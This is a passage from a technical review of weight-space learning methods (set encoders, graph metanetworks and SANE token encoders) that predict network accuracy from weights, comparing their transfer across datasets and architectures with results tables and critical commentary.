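The cross-dataset test uses the Small CNN Zoo. For each of the four datasets, the group used about 12,000 networks for training, 3,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. They trained a predictor on one dataset's networks and measured Kendall's τ on the test networks of all four.

The set encoder's headline score, an average τ of 0.761, includes the four in-distribution tests. The table separates these from the twelve tests that involve a change of dataset. The neural functionals are metanetworks with weight tying. One version is correctly invariant only to reorderings of hidden neurons. The other is also invariant to reorderings of the network's inputs and outputs, even though these change its function.

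| Predictor | Mean τ, same dataset | Mean τ, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on the flattened weights | 0.860 | 0.535 |
| StatNN | 0.899 | 0.679 |
| Neural functional, hidden neurons only | 0.918 | 0.634 |
| Neural functional, all neurons | 0.910 | 0.692 |
| Set encoder | 0.914 | 0.710 |

The set encoder transfers best, but by a small margin. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues used boosted decision trees on layer statistics for the same twelve transfers, and their scores also average 0.71. The training splits differ slightly, but this is still strong evidence that attention over all the weights predicts little better than 56 summary statistics when only the dataset changes. The version of the neural functional with the correct symmetry is best on familiar datasets but clearly worse than StatNN on new ones, so in this test better in-distribution scores did not mean better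 transfer.

Andreis and colleagues suggest that their set encoder transfers because it mixes networks from different datasets. When they trained each method on all four zoos together and plotted the resulting vectors, the set encoder's vectors were mixed across datasets, while the neural functionals' vectors formed a separate cluster for each dataset. But the neural functional that ignores all reorderings transferred almost as well despite separating the datasets.

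### Across architectures

The cross-architecture test uses two small convolutional designs. One is the Small CNN Zoo's four-layer design with 3×3 filters. The other has three convolutional layers, with eight 5×5, six 5×5 and four 2×2 filters respectively, followed by two fully connected layers. It has 2,464 weights for MNIST and 2,864 for the colour images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Andreis and colleagues contradict themselves about which design they trained on. In the main text, they say they trained the predictors on the five-layer networks and tested them on the Small CNN Zoo. This fits their remark that the graph encoder among the baselines can transfer only to filters no larger than those it trained on. In the appendix, they say they trained on about 12,000 networks per dataset from the Small CNN Zoo and tested on 750 five-layer networks. In either case, the predictor has to handle a different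 number of layers, different filter sizes and, for two of the datasets, a switch between greyscale and colour.

StatNN and the neural functionals each accept only one architecture, so they cannot be included in this comparison. The table gives τ and its spread across runs for the set encoder and the two baselines that accept more than one architecture.

| Training → test dataset | DeepSets | Graph encoder | Set encoder |
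|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST | 0.460 ± 0.001 | 0.473 ± 0.079 | 0.490 ± 0.027 |
| MNIST → CIFAR-10 | 0.508 ± 0.001 | 0.528 ± 0.065 | 0.586 ± 0.036 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.546 ± 0.001 | 0.502 ± 0.119 | 0.535 ± 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 0.507 ± 0.000 | 0.463 ± 0.131 | 0.660 ± 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | 0.459 ± 0.000 | 0.352 ± 0.104 | 0.558 ± 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.545 ± 0.000 | 0.534 ± 0.123 | 0.581 ± 0.024 |
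| SVHN → SVHN | 0.553 ± 0.000 | 0.573 ± 0.067 | 0.609 ± 0.039 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.480 ± 0.001 | 0.448 ± 0.044 | 0.531 ± 0.039 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.529 ± 0.000 | 0.539 ± 0.057 | 0.622 ± 0.057 |

The set encoder has the highest score in eight of the nine rows, and DeepSets has the highest in the other, MNIST to SVHN. The set encoder averages 0.575, against 0.510 for DeepSets and 0.490 for the graph encoder, but the size of its lead varies a lot. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 it beats DeepSets by 0.153, many times the spread across its own runs. From MNIST to MNIST the lead is 0.030 over DeepSets and 0.017 over the graph encoder, which is about as large as the set encoder's own spread and well within the graph encoder's.

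All of these scores are far below the 0.858 to 0.941 that the set encoder reached in-distribution. Both collections follow the 2020 recipe of randomly drawn hyperparameters, so a predictor that only separates failed networks from working ones could reach 0.5 to 0.6, which is close to these scores. The published scores pool all the networks, so it is hard to tell how well the set encoder ranks the working ones.

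The DeepSets column supports this suspicion, because its scores barely depend on the training data. On MNIST networks, for example, DeepSets gets 0.460, 0.459 and 0.480 from three different training sets. The most likely explanation is that DeepSets ranks networks by nearly the same simple quantity every time, perhaps the overall size of the weights. If so, that quantity alone yields a τ of about 0.51, and the set encoder's more complex architecture adds about 0.065.

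For transfer in the opposite direction between the two designs, the set encoder averages 0.51, and its lowest score is 0.418, from SVHN to MNIST. The group reports no baselines for that direction.

The encoder did better on a larger convolutional design from the public collection released with *Model Zoos*. After training on SVHN networks of its original design, it scored 0.67 on SVHN, 0.61 on MNIST and 0.68 on CIFAR-10 networks. The 2021 *Hyper-Representations* method scored 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10, even though it had trained on networks from that collection. These figures come from a single trained encoder, with no measure of spread, and the *Hyper-Representations* scores of 0.15 and 0.10 are easy to beat.

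### Transformers, and later tests

The hardest test used small vision transformers trained on MNIST, which had about five times as many weights as the convolutional networks in the encoder's training set. That set included no attention layers, but the encoder can process them because their weights are ordinary matrices, which it can treat as fully connected layers. The graph encoder could not process the transformers after training on the convolutional networks, so DeepSets was the only baseline.

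| Encoder trained on convolutional networks for | DeepSets | Set encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.198 ± 0.000 | 0.463 ± 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.197 ± 0.000 | 0.328 ± 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0.191 ± 0.000 | 0.374 ± 0.009 |

The set encoder orders 66% to 73% of pairs correctly, and DeepSets about 60%. This clear gain over the baseline is evidence that something learned from convolutional weights carries over to attention weights. However, the result comes from one easy dataset, and without a predictor trained on transformers for comparison, it is unclear how close the encoder came to the best achievable score.

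The encoder has no separate representation for residual connections, the shortcuts in ResNets and transformers. Andreis and colleagues proposed adding special codes for them but did not test this.

Later researchers have cited the method more than they have tested it. *Finite Probes Suffice* reprints its in-distribution scores on the Small CNN Zoo without rerunning it. The best method in that paper, which feeds learned inputs through each network and records the activations, scores between 0.957 and 0.966 on the same four datasets, compared with 0.858 to 0.941 for the set encoder. But this method runs the networks, which gives it an advantage, and the comparison does not involve transfer. *Interfaces and Modules* tests transfer to unseen transformer architectures, with graph-based and weight-tied baselines but no set encoder. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in November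 2026, list the set encoder among methods that researchers had applied only to networks with up to tens of thousands of weights.

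## Graph encoders tested on mixed architectures

The set encoder accepts networks of any shape, but it needs a penalty to learn that the order of hidden neurons is irrelevant, and it cannot represent the shortcuts in a ResNet. A graph metanetwork (GMN) handles both through its representation of the input network. Two groups published such designs at about the same time and tested them on zoos of mixed architectures: Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, and Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*.

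### From layers to a graph

A fully connected layer can be represented as a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Convolutions need more care because they reuse the same weights across the image. A 2×2 filter moving over a 4×4 image in steps of two has four weights, but a graph with one node for every computed number would need 16 edges for it, and more for larger images. Both groups therefore use one node per channel, regardless of image size.

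| Component | Lim and colleagues | Kofinas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biases | Edges from one extra node per layer | Numbers on the neurons' own nodes |
| Convolution | One edge per filter position, labelled with that position | One edge that carries the whole filter, padded with zeros to a maximum size |
| Normalization | Two extra nodes (learned shift and scale), with edges to every neuron of the layer | A second copy of the neurons; each copy holds its shift, and the edge leading to it holds its scale |
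| Shortcut | Edges with the constant value 1 | Edges with the constant value 1 |
| Attention | Nodes for the features of the input, the attention vectors and the output; ordinary edges for the weights | The same nodes; each edge into the attention vectors carries three weights at once |

Some of these choices affect what the predictor can compute easily. For example, the extra bias node lets all the biases of a layer influence one another in one step, whereas biases on separate nodes need at least two. Kofinas and colleagues also label each node with its neuron's activation function, since two networks with identical weights can behave very differently if one uses ReLU and the other a sigmoid.

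### From the graph to a prediction

Every node and edge starts with a short list of numbers, its features. An edge has its weight, the number of its layer and a code for the type of connection. The GMN then updates these features over several rounds of message passing. Leaving out an optional feature for the whole graph, one round in the design of Lim and colleagues is

$$v_i\leftarrow\phi_2\Big(v_i,\;\sum_{j}\phi_1(v_i,v_j,e_{ij})\Big),\qquad e_{ij}\leftarrow\phi_3(v_i,v_j,e_{ij}),$$

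where $v_i$ are the features of node $i$, $e_{ij}$ those of the edge between $i$ and $j$, and the sum runs over the neighbours of $i$. The functions $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ are small neural networks, and the GMN applies the same three to every node and edge. Messages can travel against the direction of computation as well as along it. After $t$ rounds, a node's features can depend on anything up to $t$ edges away.

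The last step, the readout, turns the graph into one number. Lim and colleagues average the final features of all edges and pass the result through another small network. Kofinas and colleagues instead concatenate the features of the output nodes. They also built two versions of the layers that process the graph before the readout. NG-GNN passes messages along edges and multiplies node features by factors computed from the weights, much as the input network multiplies activations by weights. NG-T is a transformer in which every node attends to every other, with edge features included in the attention.

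For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and two neurons, with incoming weights (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and (0.7, −0.3, 0.5), and $\phi_1$ has learned to square each weight. After one round, the first neuron has a value of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.21 and the second has a value of 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.83. Swapping the neurons swaps these values but leaves their sum (1.04) and mean (0.52) unchanged. Adding a copy of each neuron requires no new parameters, because the same $\phi_1$ applies to the new edges, but it doubles the sum to 2.08 while the mean stays at 0.52.

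### Neuron order and network size

Permutation symmetry holds because reordering the hidden neurons of a layer only changes the order in which the nodes are listed, and neither the sums over neighbours nor the readout depends on that order. Reordering inputs or outputs, such as exchanging the outputs for "cat" and "dog", changes the function, so both designs give each input and output node its own label. Shortcuts tie neurons in different layers together, so these neurons can be reordered only jointly. The extra edges impose exactly this restriction, so shortcuts need no special treatment. Lim and colleagues prove that every relabelling that preserves the structure of a network's full computation graph leaves its function unchanged, and that GMNs respect all such relabellings. For the compact graphs they use in practice, they only conjecture the first result.

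Attention layers are an exception. They compute a query, a key and a value vector from each input, and compare queries with keys to decide how much of each value to use. Reordering the entries of the queries and keys in the same way, while leaving the values alone, does not change the output. But both graphs attach all three sets of weights to the same nodes, so this reordering produces a different graph and possibly a different prediction. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, who give the values their own nodes, describe the earlier graphs as modelling the symmetry imperfectly. Lim and colleagues also left out labels for the attention heads (groups of vector entries that the layer processes in parallel), so their GMN cannot identify which entries belong to which head.

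Because $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ each process one node or edge at a time, the number of learned parameters does not depend on the width or depth of the input network. However, in the design of Kofinas and colleagues, a filter larger than the chosen maximum does not fit on an edge. Their design also has a separate learned label for each layer position, so the extra layers of a network deeper than any in the training set have untrained labels. In either design, a new kind of layer has an untrained label.

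Width causes a different problem because the GMN of Lim and colleagues sums messages at each node. A wider layer can therefore send larger totals to the next one even if the network is no better. To address this, later designs rescale the weights and replace the sums with means.

### Wider networks of familiar types

Lim and colleagues trained two zoos of networks on CIFAR-10, Varying CNNs and Diverse Architectures. Varying CNNs contains about 30,000 convolutional networks with 970 to 21,165 weights. They have one to three convolutional layers, 24, 28 or 32 channels, one or two fully connected layers and one of two kinds of normalization. Diverse Architectures contains about 6,000 networks of each of five types, and its networks have 970 to 87,658 weights. The types are ordinary convolutional networks, one-dimensional convolutional networks that treat an image as a single row of pixels, DeepSets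 classifiers that treat it as a set of pixels, ResNets and vision transformers. The group drew the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and label smoothing at random. Accuracies run from 10% to 77.5% in Varying CNNs and from 7.5% to 87.8% in Diverse Architectures, so the best networks are far more accurate than those of the Small CNN Zoo.

They compared the GMN with two other predictors. The Deep Meta Classifier (DMC) runs a one-dimensional convolutional network over the flattened weights. The other predictor applies DeepSets to the weights as an unordered set, and is separate from the DeepSets image classifiers in the zoo. Each predictor had about 750,000 parameters, and the scores are averages over five seeds.

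In the first regime, the predictors trained on 15,000 networks, about half of each zoo, and in the second on 1,500. In the third, they trained only on the narrowest networks of each type and predicted the accuracy of wider ones. For both kinds of convolutional network, the training networks had 24 channels and the test networks had 28 or 32. The training and test widths were 32 and 64 for DeepSets classifiers, 16 and 32 for ResNets, and 32 and 48 for vision transformers.

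| Training networks | Predictor | Varying CNNs, R² | Varying CNNs, τ | Diverse Architectures, R² | Diverse Architectures, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | DeepSets | 0.778 | 0.697 | 0.562 | 0.559 |
| 15,000 | DMC | 0.948 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.883 |
| 15,000 | GMN | 0.978 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| 1,500 | DeepSets | 0.692 | 0.648 | 0.126 | 0.290 |
| 1,500 | DMC | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.758 |
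| 1,500 | GMN | 0.876 | 0.797 | 0.918 | 0.828 |
| Narrowest only | DeepSets | 0.741 | 0.683 | 0.128 | 0.380 |
| Narrowest only | DMC | 0.387 | 0.760 | near 0 | 0.566 |
| Narrowest only | GMN | 0.891 | 0.870 | 0.768 | 0.780 |

The GMN has the highest score in every column of every regime, and its lead is largest on wider networks. On these, it beats DMC in τ by 0.110 on Varying CNNs and 0.214 on Diverse Architectures, compared with 0.039 and 0.025 when the training and test networks have the same mix of widths. On wider CNNs, DMC preserves much of the performance ranking but predicts the actual values poorly, and its R² varies a lot between seeds (standard deviation 0.229).

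Even so, the GMN loses accuracy on wider networks, with τ falling by 0.045 on Varying CNNs and by 0.128 on Diverse Architectures. Less training data may explain some of the drop, because only about 8,000 networks in the first zoo and 11,000 in the second were narrow enough to train on and not set aside for validation. It cannot explain most of the drop on Diverse Architectures, though, since a much larger cut there, from 15,000 networks to 1,500, lowered τ by only 0.080. Lim and colleagues don't report results for a GMN trained on wide networks and tested on other wide networks, which would be a cleaner comparison.

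The scores for Diverse Architectures also pool the five architecture types, which a predictor can tell apart from the graph alone. The overall τ may therefore be high even if ranking is much weaker within one type, such as the vision transformers. Lim and colleagues don't report scores for each type.

The more basic limitation is that the test networks in the third regime differ little from the training networks. All five types and all the depths are in the training set, and the test networks are between 1.17 and 2 times as wide as the training ones. The largest test network has less than a hundredth of the weights of a ResNet-18. Ma and colleagues later described the success of these early tests as limited.

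### New combinations of familiar parts

To test whether a single predictor could learn from many architectures at once, Kofinas and colleagues built CNN Wild Park, a zoo of 2,800 small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 to 1,000 epochs. They kept 117,241 checkpoints from these networks. The networks have two to five layers, and each layer has 4, 8, 16 or 32 channels, filters of size 3, 5 or 7, and one of six activation functions, including the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. Shortcuts can join any two non-adjacent layers.

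The group compared both of its encoders with StatNN and repeated the comparison on the CIFAR-10 networks of the Small CNN Zoo. The table gives τ.

| Predictor | Small CNN Zoo (CIFAR-10) | CNN Wild Park |
|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.915 ± 0.002 | 0.719 ± 0.010 |
| NG-GNN | 0.931 ± 0.002 | 0.804 ± 0.009 |
| NG-T | 0.935 ± 0.000 | 0.817 ± 0.007 |
| NG-GNN without activation labels | – | 0.778 ± 0.018 |
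| NG-T without activation labels | – | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

The graph encoders beat StatNN by about 0.09 to 0.10 when the architectures vary, but by only 0.02 when they don't. Kofinas and colleagues conclude that the architecture provides crucial information that the parameters alone lack. The last two rows support this, but they also complicate the comparison with StatNN. Without the activation labels, NG-T does about as well as StatNN, which didn't have those labels either. Most of NG-T's advantage may therefore come from knowing which activation functions a network uses, not from a better reading of its weights. Kofinas and colleagues don't report a baseline that sees only the architecture, which would show how well that information alone predicts performance.

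The group split CNN Wild Park by training run, so its test networks are "unseen" only in a modest sense. Each layer has 72 possible combinations of channels, filter size and activation function, so a test network with four or five layers will almost never match a training network exactly. But every part of it, and every depth and width, also occurs in the training set. The test therefore measures how well a predictor handles new combinations of known parts, which is useful to someone choosing among many variants of a known design, but not how well it extrapolates to new depths, widths or layer types. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026), whose encoder processes layers in the order the network computes them, reports higher scores than both encoders on the same zoo.

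Kofinas and colleagues tested wider networks only on a different task, learned optimisation, in which a metanetwork trains another network by proposing updates to its weights. They trained the optimisers on a three-layer Fashion-MNIST network with 16, 32 and 32 channels, then used them to train a CIFAR-10 network with 32, 64 and 64. After 1,000 steps, the CIFAR-10 network reached 64.4% accuracy with NG-GNN and 60.8% with NG-T, compared with 59.1% with the best learned optimiser that ignores the graph and 54.8% with Adam. On the Fashion-MNIST network, NG-T reached 86.5% and NG-GNN 85.9%, so the encoder that did better on the familiar network again did worse on the new one. The result is encouraging for transfer to networks twice as wide, but an optimiser also receives the gradients of the network it trains, which an accuracy predictor does not.

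### Thirteen ways to store a 3D object

*Weight Space Representation Learning on Diverse NeRF Architectures* (Ballerini, Zama Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) tests a larger change of architecture. It applies the GMN of Lim and colleagues to 13 architectures of neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that each store one 3D object or scene by mapping a point in space to a colour and a density. The tasks are to classify the stored object, retrieve the same object in another architecture and answer questions about it in words. None of these is accuracy prediction, but the results are direct evidence on whether one graph encoder gives different architectures a common representation.

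The 13 architectures belong to three families: plain fully connected networks (MLPs), networks that look up features on three planes (tri-planes), and networks that look them up in hash tables, which are compact lists indexed by a fixed scrambling function. The training set included one architecture from each family, and the other ten were variants that did not appear in it. The encoder was trained to produce a vector from which a decoder could reconstruct the object. A second version added a contrastive objective, which pulls together the vectors of the same object stored in different architectures and pushes other pairs apart.

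A classifier trained on vectors from all three familiar architectures then had to name the object in each unseen variant, choosing among 13 classes.

| Family | Change from the training architecture | Accuracy, redrawing only | Accuracy, with contrastive objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Two hidden layers instead of three | 91.3% | 85.9% |
| MLP | Hidden width 32 instead of 64 | 87.4% | 83.8% |
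| Tri-plane | Two hidden layers instead of three | 93.2% | 87.0% |
| Tri-plane | Hidden width 32 instead of 64 | 88.3% | 84.1% |
| Tri-plane | Plane resolution 16 instead of 32 | 24.8% | 72.1% |
| Tri-plane | 8 feature channels instead of 16 | 69.4% | 30.8% |
| Hash table | Two hidden layers instead of three | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Hash table | Hidden width 32 instead of 64 | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| Hash table | Three tables instead of four | 88.3% | 86.8% |
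| Hash table | Half as many entries per table | 24.5% | 27.8% |

On the familiar architectures, the version without the contrastive objective scores 92% to 94%. Removing a hidden layer or halving the hidden width lowers the score by at most about six points. Halving the number of hash table entries or the resolution of the planes lowers it to about 25%, although the graph construction handles these variants without difficulty. A plausible reason for the drop with hash tables is that the table size determines which points in space share an entry, so changing the size changes which places each entry refers to.

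Transfer between families almost disappears. When Ballerini and colleagues trained the encoder and the classifier on a single family, accuracy on variants from the other two was between 4% and 21%, against about 8% for random guessing. When they trained the encoder on all three families with the redrawing objective alone, the vectors for each class of object still formed three separate clusters, one per architecture. A classifier trained only on the MLP vectors then scored 93.8% on MLPs but 25.3% on tri-planes and 19.3% on hash tables. The contrastive objective raised accuracy to 58.6% on tri-planes and 56.6% on hash tables, and lowered it to 91.5% on MLPs. Neither Lim and colleagues nor Kofinas and colleagues used an objective of this kind for accuracy prediction.

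### Accepting an architecture and generalizing to it

A graph encoder that can process any architecture may still predict poorly on new ones. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On The Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, prove that GMNs, NG-GNN and two weight-tied designs have the same expressive power, and that they can approximate any quantity that depends only on the function of the input network, such as its accuracy on a fixed dataset. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. Training selects parameters that fit the networks in the zoo, and many such choices give the same predictions for those networks but different predictions for a new architecture.

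Kalogeropoulos and colleagues provide the clearest accuracy-prediction test of graph encoders on mixed architectures, using vision transformers of about 2 to 48 million weights. The test architectures were absent from the training set but within the same range of sizes. An ordinary graph metanetwork (GMN) reached τ = 0.577 and R² = 0.491, below StatNN's 0.795 and 0.554. The GMN also trailed StatNN when all the transformers shared one architecture of about 21 million weights, but by less (τ of 0.804 against 0.877). Memory limits may explain part of the GMN's weakness. With the fixed architecture, only one round of message passing fitted on a 64 GB graphics processor, so each node received information only from its immediate neighbours. A GMN that pools neurons into layers avoids much of this memory use and performs better.

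A graph encoder can accept an architecture as input without generalizing to it, and this also happens when translating weights between architectures. *CrossGMN* (2026) uses a graph metanetwork to turn the weights of one network into weights for a network of another shape, and measures the benefit as a speedup, where 1 means no gain. The speedup was 2.2 to 3.8 on networks that store new kinds of images but have familiar architectures. It was 1.06 on source networks wider and deeper than those in training, and only 51% of those cases showed any gain.

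A stricter test of accuracy prediction than any of these would train a GMN on four of the five architecture types in Diverse Architectures and have it predict the accuracy of networks of the fifth type. Lim and colleagues do not report such a test. The closest result comes from the set encoder, which ranked small vision transformers moderately well after training only on convolutional networks.

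## Token encoders trained on mixed collections and on Hugging Face models

Graph encoders run short of memory on large networks because they need an edge for every weight. A token encoder cuts the weights into slices of fixed length and processes a few hundred slices at a time, so training memory hardly depends on the size of the input network. A group at the University of St. Gallen has built a series of such encoders. The first, in 2024, was trained on one architecture at a time. By late 2025 the group was training on 2,000 networks from Hugging Face, a public repository of more than a million trained networks. The group mainly studies how to generate new weights, so it has published much less on accuracy prediction, and most of that work doesn't test transfer in the strict sense.

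### How SANE reads a network

*Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) introduced SANE (Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings). An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses its input into a short vector called an embedding, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from that vector. Training one on networks requires their weights but not their accuracies. The group's earlier *Hyper-Representations* methods compressed all of a network's weights at once, which limited them to small networks that all had the same number of weights.

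SANE first reshapes each layer into a matrix with one row per output channel. It then cuts each row into tokens of $d_t$ numbers and fills up the last token of the row with zeros. A layer with $c_{out}$ output channels and $c_r$ weights per channel therefore yields

$$n = c_{out}\left\lceil \frac{c_r}{d_t}\right\rceil$$

tokens. The group's later work on ResNet-18 used $d_t=288$. At that size, a convolution from 64 channels to 64 channels with 3×3 filters has 576 weights per output channel and gives 128 tokens with no padding. A 3×3 convolution that reads a colour image has only 27 weights per output channel, so 261 of the 288 entries in each of its tokens are zeros.

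A SANE token never combines weights from two neurons, whereas the set encoder's chunks can. Reordering the neurons of a layer therefore moves whole tokens within that layer. It also shuffles the entries inside the next layer's tokens, so SANE still has to deal with permutation symmetry. Each token has a position code that gives its place in the whole sequence, its layer number and its place within the layer.

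Before training, SANE standardizes the weights of each layer and reorders the neurons of every network to match one reference network as closely as possible. The encoder and decoder, both transformers, then train on windows, which are random runs of consecutive tokens. For a window $T$ with reconstruction $\hat T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=(1-\gamma)\,\lVert M\odot(T-\hat T)\rVert^2+\gamma\,\mathcal L_c ,$$

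where the mask $M$ is 1 for real weights and 0 for padding, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the contrastive loss, compares two versions of the same window, one from the aligned network and one from a copy with its neurons reordered, with noise as a further alteration. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are short vectors computed from the two embeddings, then

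$$\mathcal L_c=-\log\frac{\exp(s(p_i,p_j)/\kappa)}{\sum_{m\neq i}\exp(s(p_i,p_m)/\kappa)},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, $\kappa$ is a constant and the sum runs over the other windows in the batch. The loss is small when the two versions have similar embeddings and other windows have different ones, so it teaches the encoder to ignore the order of neurons.

To predict a property, the trained encoder processes the whole network in consecutive windows, with some neighbouring tokens on each side for context. SANE averages the embeddings of all $N$ tokens,

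$$\bar z=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}z_n ,$$

and a small model, usually a linear one called a probe, maps $\bar z$ to the accuracy. Only the probe needs networks with recorded accuracies. Since an average can take any number of tokens, networks of every size produce a vector of the same length.

Splitting the tokens into windows makes SANE practical for ResNets. A ResNet-18 gives about 50,000 tokens, and attention among all of them would take 2.5 billion comparisons. Attention within a window of 256 tokens takes 65,536 comparisons, and about 195 such windows cover the network. Schürholt and colleagues used SANE on networks up to the size of a ResNet-101.

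### Results on one architecture at a time

Schürholt and colleagues used SANE to predict model properties on six zoos, some of small convolutional networks with roughly 2,500 to 12,000 weights and others of ResNet-18s with about 12 million. SANE matched the best earlier methods on the small networks. On the ResNets it did about as well as the baselines, which included layer statistics. That is a modest result for an encoder whose ResNet-18 version has about 865 million parameters, some 70 times as many as the networks it encodes.

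SANE's embeddings behaved much like some existing measures of weight-matrix quality, even on zoos whose architectures and training data differed from those of its training zoo. This suggests that the embeddings carry some general information about networks, but it doesn't show that a probe fitted to one zoo would give good predictions on another.

SANE can tokenize networks of any architecture, but its preprocessing requires every network to have the same layers. It aligns the networks to a reference network and standardizes their weights with each layer's mean and standard deviation over the whole zoo. Without standardization, the layers with the largest weights dominate the squared error, so the autoencoder reconstructs those layers well and shrinks the weights of the others towards their mean. The reconstructed network may then do no better than random guessing.

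### Several zoos at once

Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, moved the normalization from the data into the loss. They standardize each target token and its reconstruction with the target's own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, calculated over its real weights only. Because they subtract the same $\mu$ from both, it cancels:

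$$\sum_i M_i\left(\frac{T_i-\mu}{\sigma}-\frac{\hat T_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i M_i\,(T_i-\hat T_i)^2 .$$

In effect, the new loss measures each error relative to the spread of the weights in that token. An error of 0.005 counts a hundred times as much in a token whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.01 as in one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The loss does not require matching layers across networks.

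The mask matters because padded zeros distort a token's standard deviation. For example, a token with real weights 0.1 and −0.1 and two padded zeros has a standard deviation of 0.1 over the real weights but about 0.071 over all four entries, so counting the zeros would double the penalty for every error in that token. When the group left out the mask, the reconstructions were strongly biased, most of all in normalization layers.

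The new loss allows mixed architectures, but the experiments mixed only datasets, with one set of encoders trained on small convolutional networks and the other on ResNet-18s. The experiments evaluated only generated weights, by decoding new networks from the embedding space and measuring their image classification accuracy. The study reports no results for property prediction, in or out of distribution. It does help to answer whether a more varied zoo improves transfer or a larger one would do as well, which also matters for predictors.

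An encoder trained on ResNet-18s from both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) beat the encoders trained on one dataset by 29.65 percentage points on average, but the combined zoo was also twice as large. An appendix adds single-dataset zoos as large as the combined one. The table gives the accuracy of the generated networks, in per cent. The last column averages the three datasets shown plus SVHN and EuroSAT (satellite images).

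| Encoder's training networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from CIFAR-10 | 30.2 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 23.3 |
| 100 from CIFAR-100 | 18.5 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| 200 from CIFAR-10 | 60.1 | 21.2 | 14.7 | 43.2 |
| 200 from CIFAR-100 | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 43.0 |
| 100 from each | 62.5 | 32.0 | 27.2 | 49.5 |

Doubling the number of networks from one dataset raised the mean by 20 to 27 points, while mixing datasets at equal size added a little over six points. Mixing helped on every dataset in the table, but the number of networks accounts for most of the reported gain. Falk and colleagues, using up to 300 networks from one to three datasets, found that adding networks from a single dataset stopped helping sooner than adding varied ones. Adding datasets without enough networks from each made results worse. On the small convolutional networks, the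 mixed zoo averaged 73.3%, slightly above the 72.9% from SVHN networks alone.

The tests on new datasets also used information about those datasets. The autoencoder's training had not involved them, but to generate networks for a dataset, the group gave the encoder five networks already trained on it, sampled 200 candidates and kept the ten that did best on validation data.

### Training on Hugging Face

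In a second study from the same year, *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) did mix architectures. They searched Hugging Face for image classification, segmentation, depth estimation and object detection models, and found 22,055. They kept those that loaded properly and that their method could cut into tokens, up to a limit of 2,000 for training and 200 for validation. The collection contains 171 billion weights. Transformers make up 42% of it and convolutional networks 22%, while 31% have names that don't reveal their architecture. About half of the networks were trained on variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the rest came with no information about their training data. The group wanted one encoder for all of these networks rather than a separate expert for each base model.

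This took several changes to SANE besides the masked normalization:

- Dense tokens. The encoder flattens a whole layer before cutting it, so only the last token of a layer needs padding. This reduced the collection from about 730 million tokens of 288 numbers to about 600 million of 230. The cost is that a token can now contain weights from two neurons, as in the set encoder.
- Fixed position codes. SANE had learned a vector for each position, and its ResNet-18 version spent about 57 million parameters on them. The largest Hugging Face network in the collection has 1.3 billion weights and 4.5 million tokens, so the group switched to sine and cosine functions of the position, which have no parameters.
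- No alignment or reordering. One can't tell which neurons are interchangeable without knowing the architecture, so the contrastive loss uses only noise and masking. Nothing in the training now teaches the encoder about permutation symmetry.

It is unclear how the Hugging Face study calculates its normalization, which it also calls "per-token" but describes as using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of tokens. Taken literally, that would divide every error in a batch by the same number and not correct for differences between layers. In a test on ResNet-18 zoos, networks generated with the masked version reached 60.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 68.6% for the old layer-by-layer method. The masked version did better on CIFAR-100 (29.0% against 20.4%) and Tiny-ImageNet (24.8% against 11.7%).

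### Property prediction with the Hugging Face encoder

Falk and colleagues report accuracy predictions from the Hugging Face encoder only in an appendix. They took 100 ResNet-18s from each of three zoos in the public *Model Zoos* collection, at epochs 1, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. For each zoo, they fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of 70% of the networks and tested it on held-out networks. The table gives R² for test accuracy, with two encoders trained on ResNet-18 zoos for comparison.

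| Encoder trained on | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-100 networks | Tiny-ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18s from CIFAR-10 | 0.917 | 0.956 | 0.950 |
| ResNet-18s from CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.957 |
| Hugging Face networks | 0.694 | 0.916 | 0.903 |

The encoders transfer well across datasets. The encoder trained on CIFAR-10 networks scores almost as high on CIFAR-100 networks as the one trained on CIFAR-100, and both score well on Tiny-ImageNet networks, which neither was trained on. The Hugging Face encoder scores about 0.05 lower on two of the zoos and more than 0.2 lower on the CIFAR-10 networks. It also scores lower at predicting the generalization gap, with 0.538 on the CIFAR-10 zoo compared with 0.759 and 0.776 for the other two encoders.

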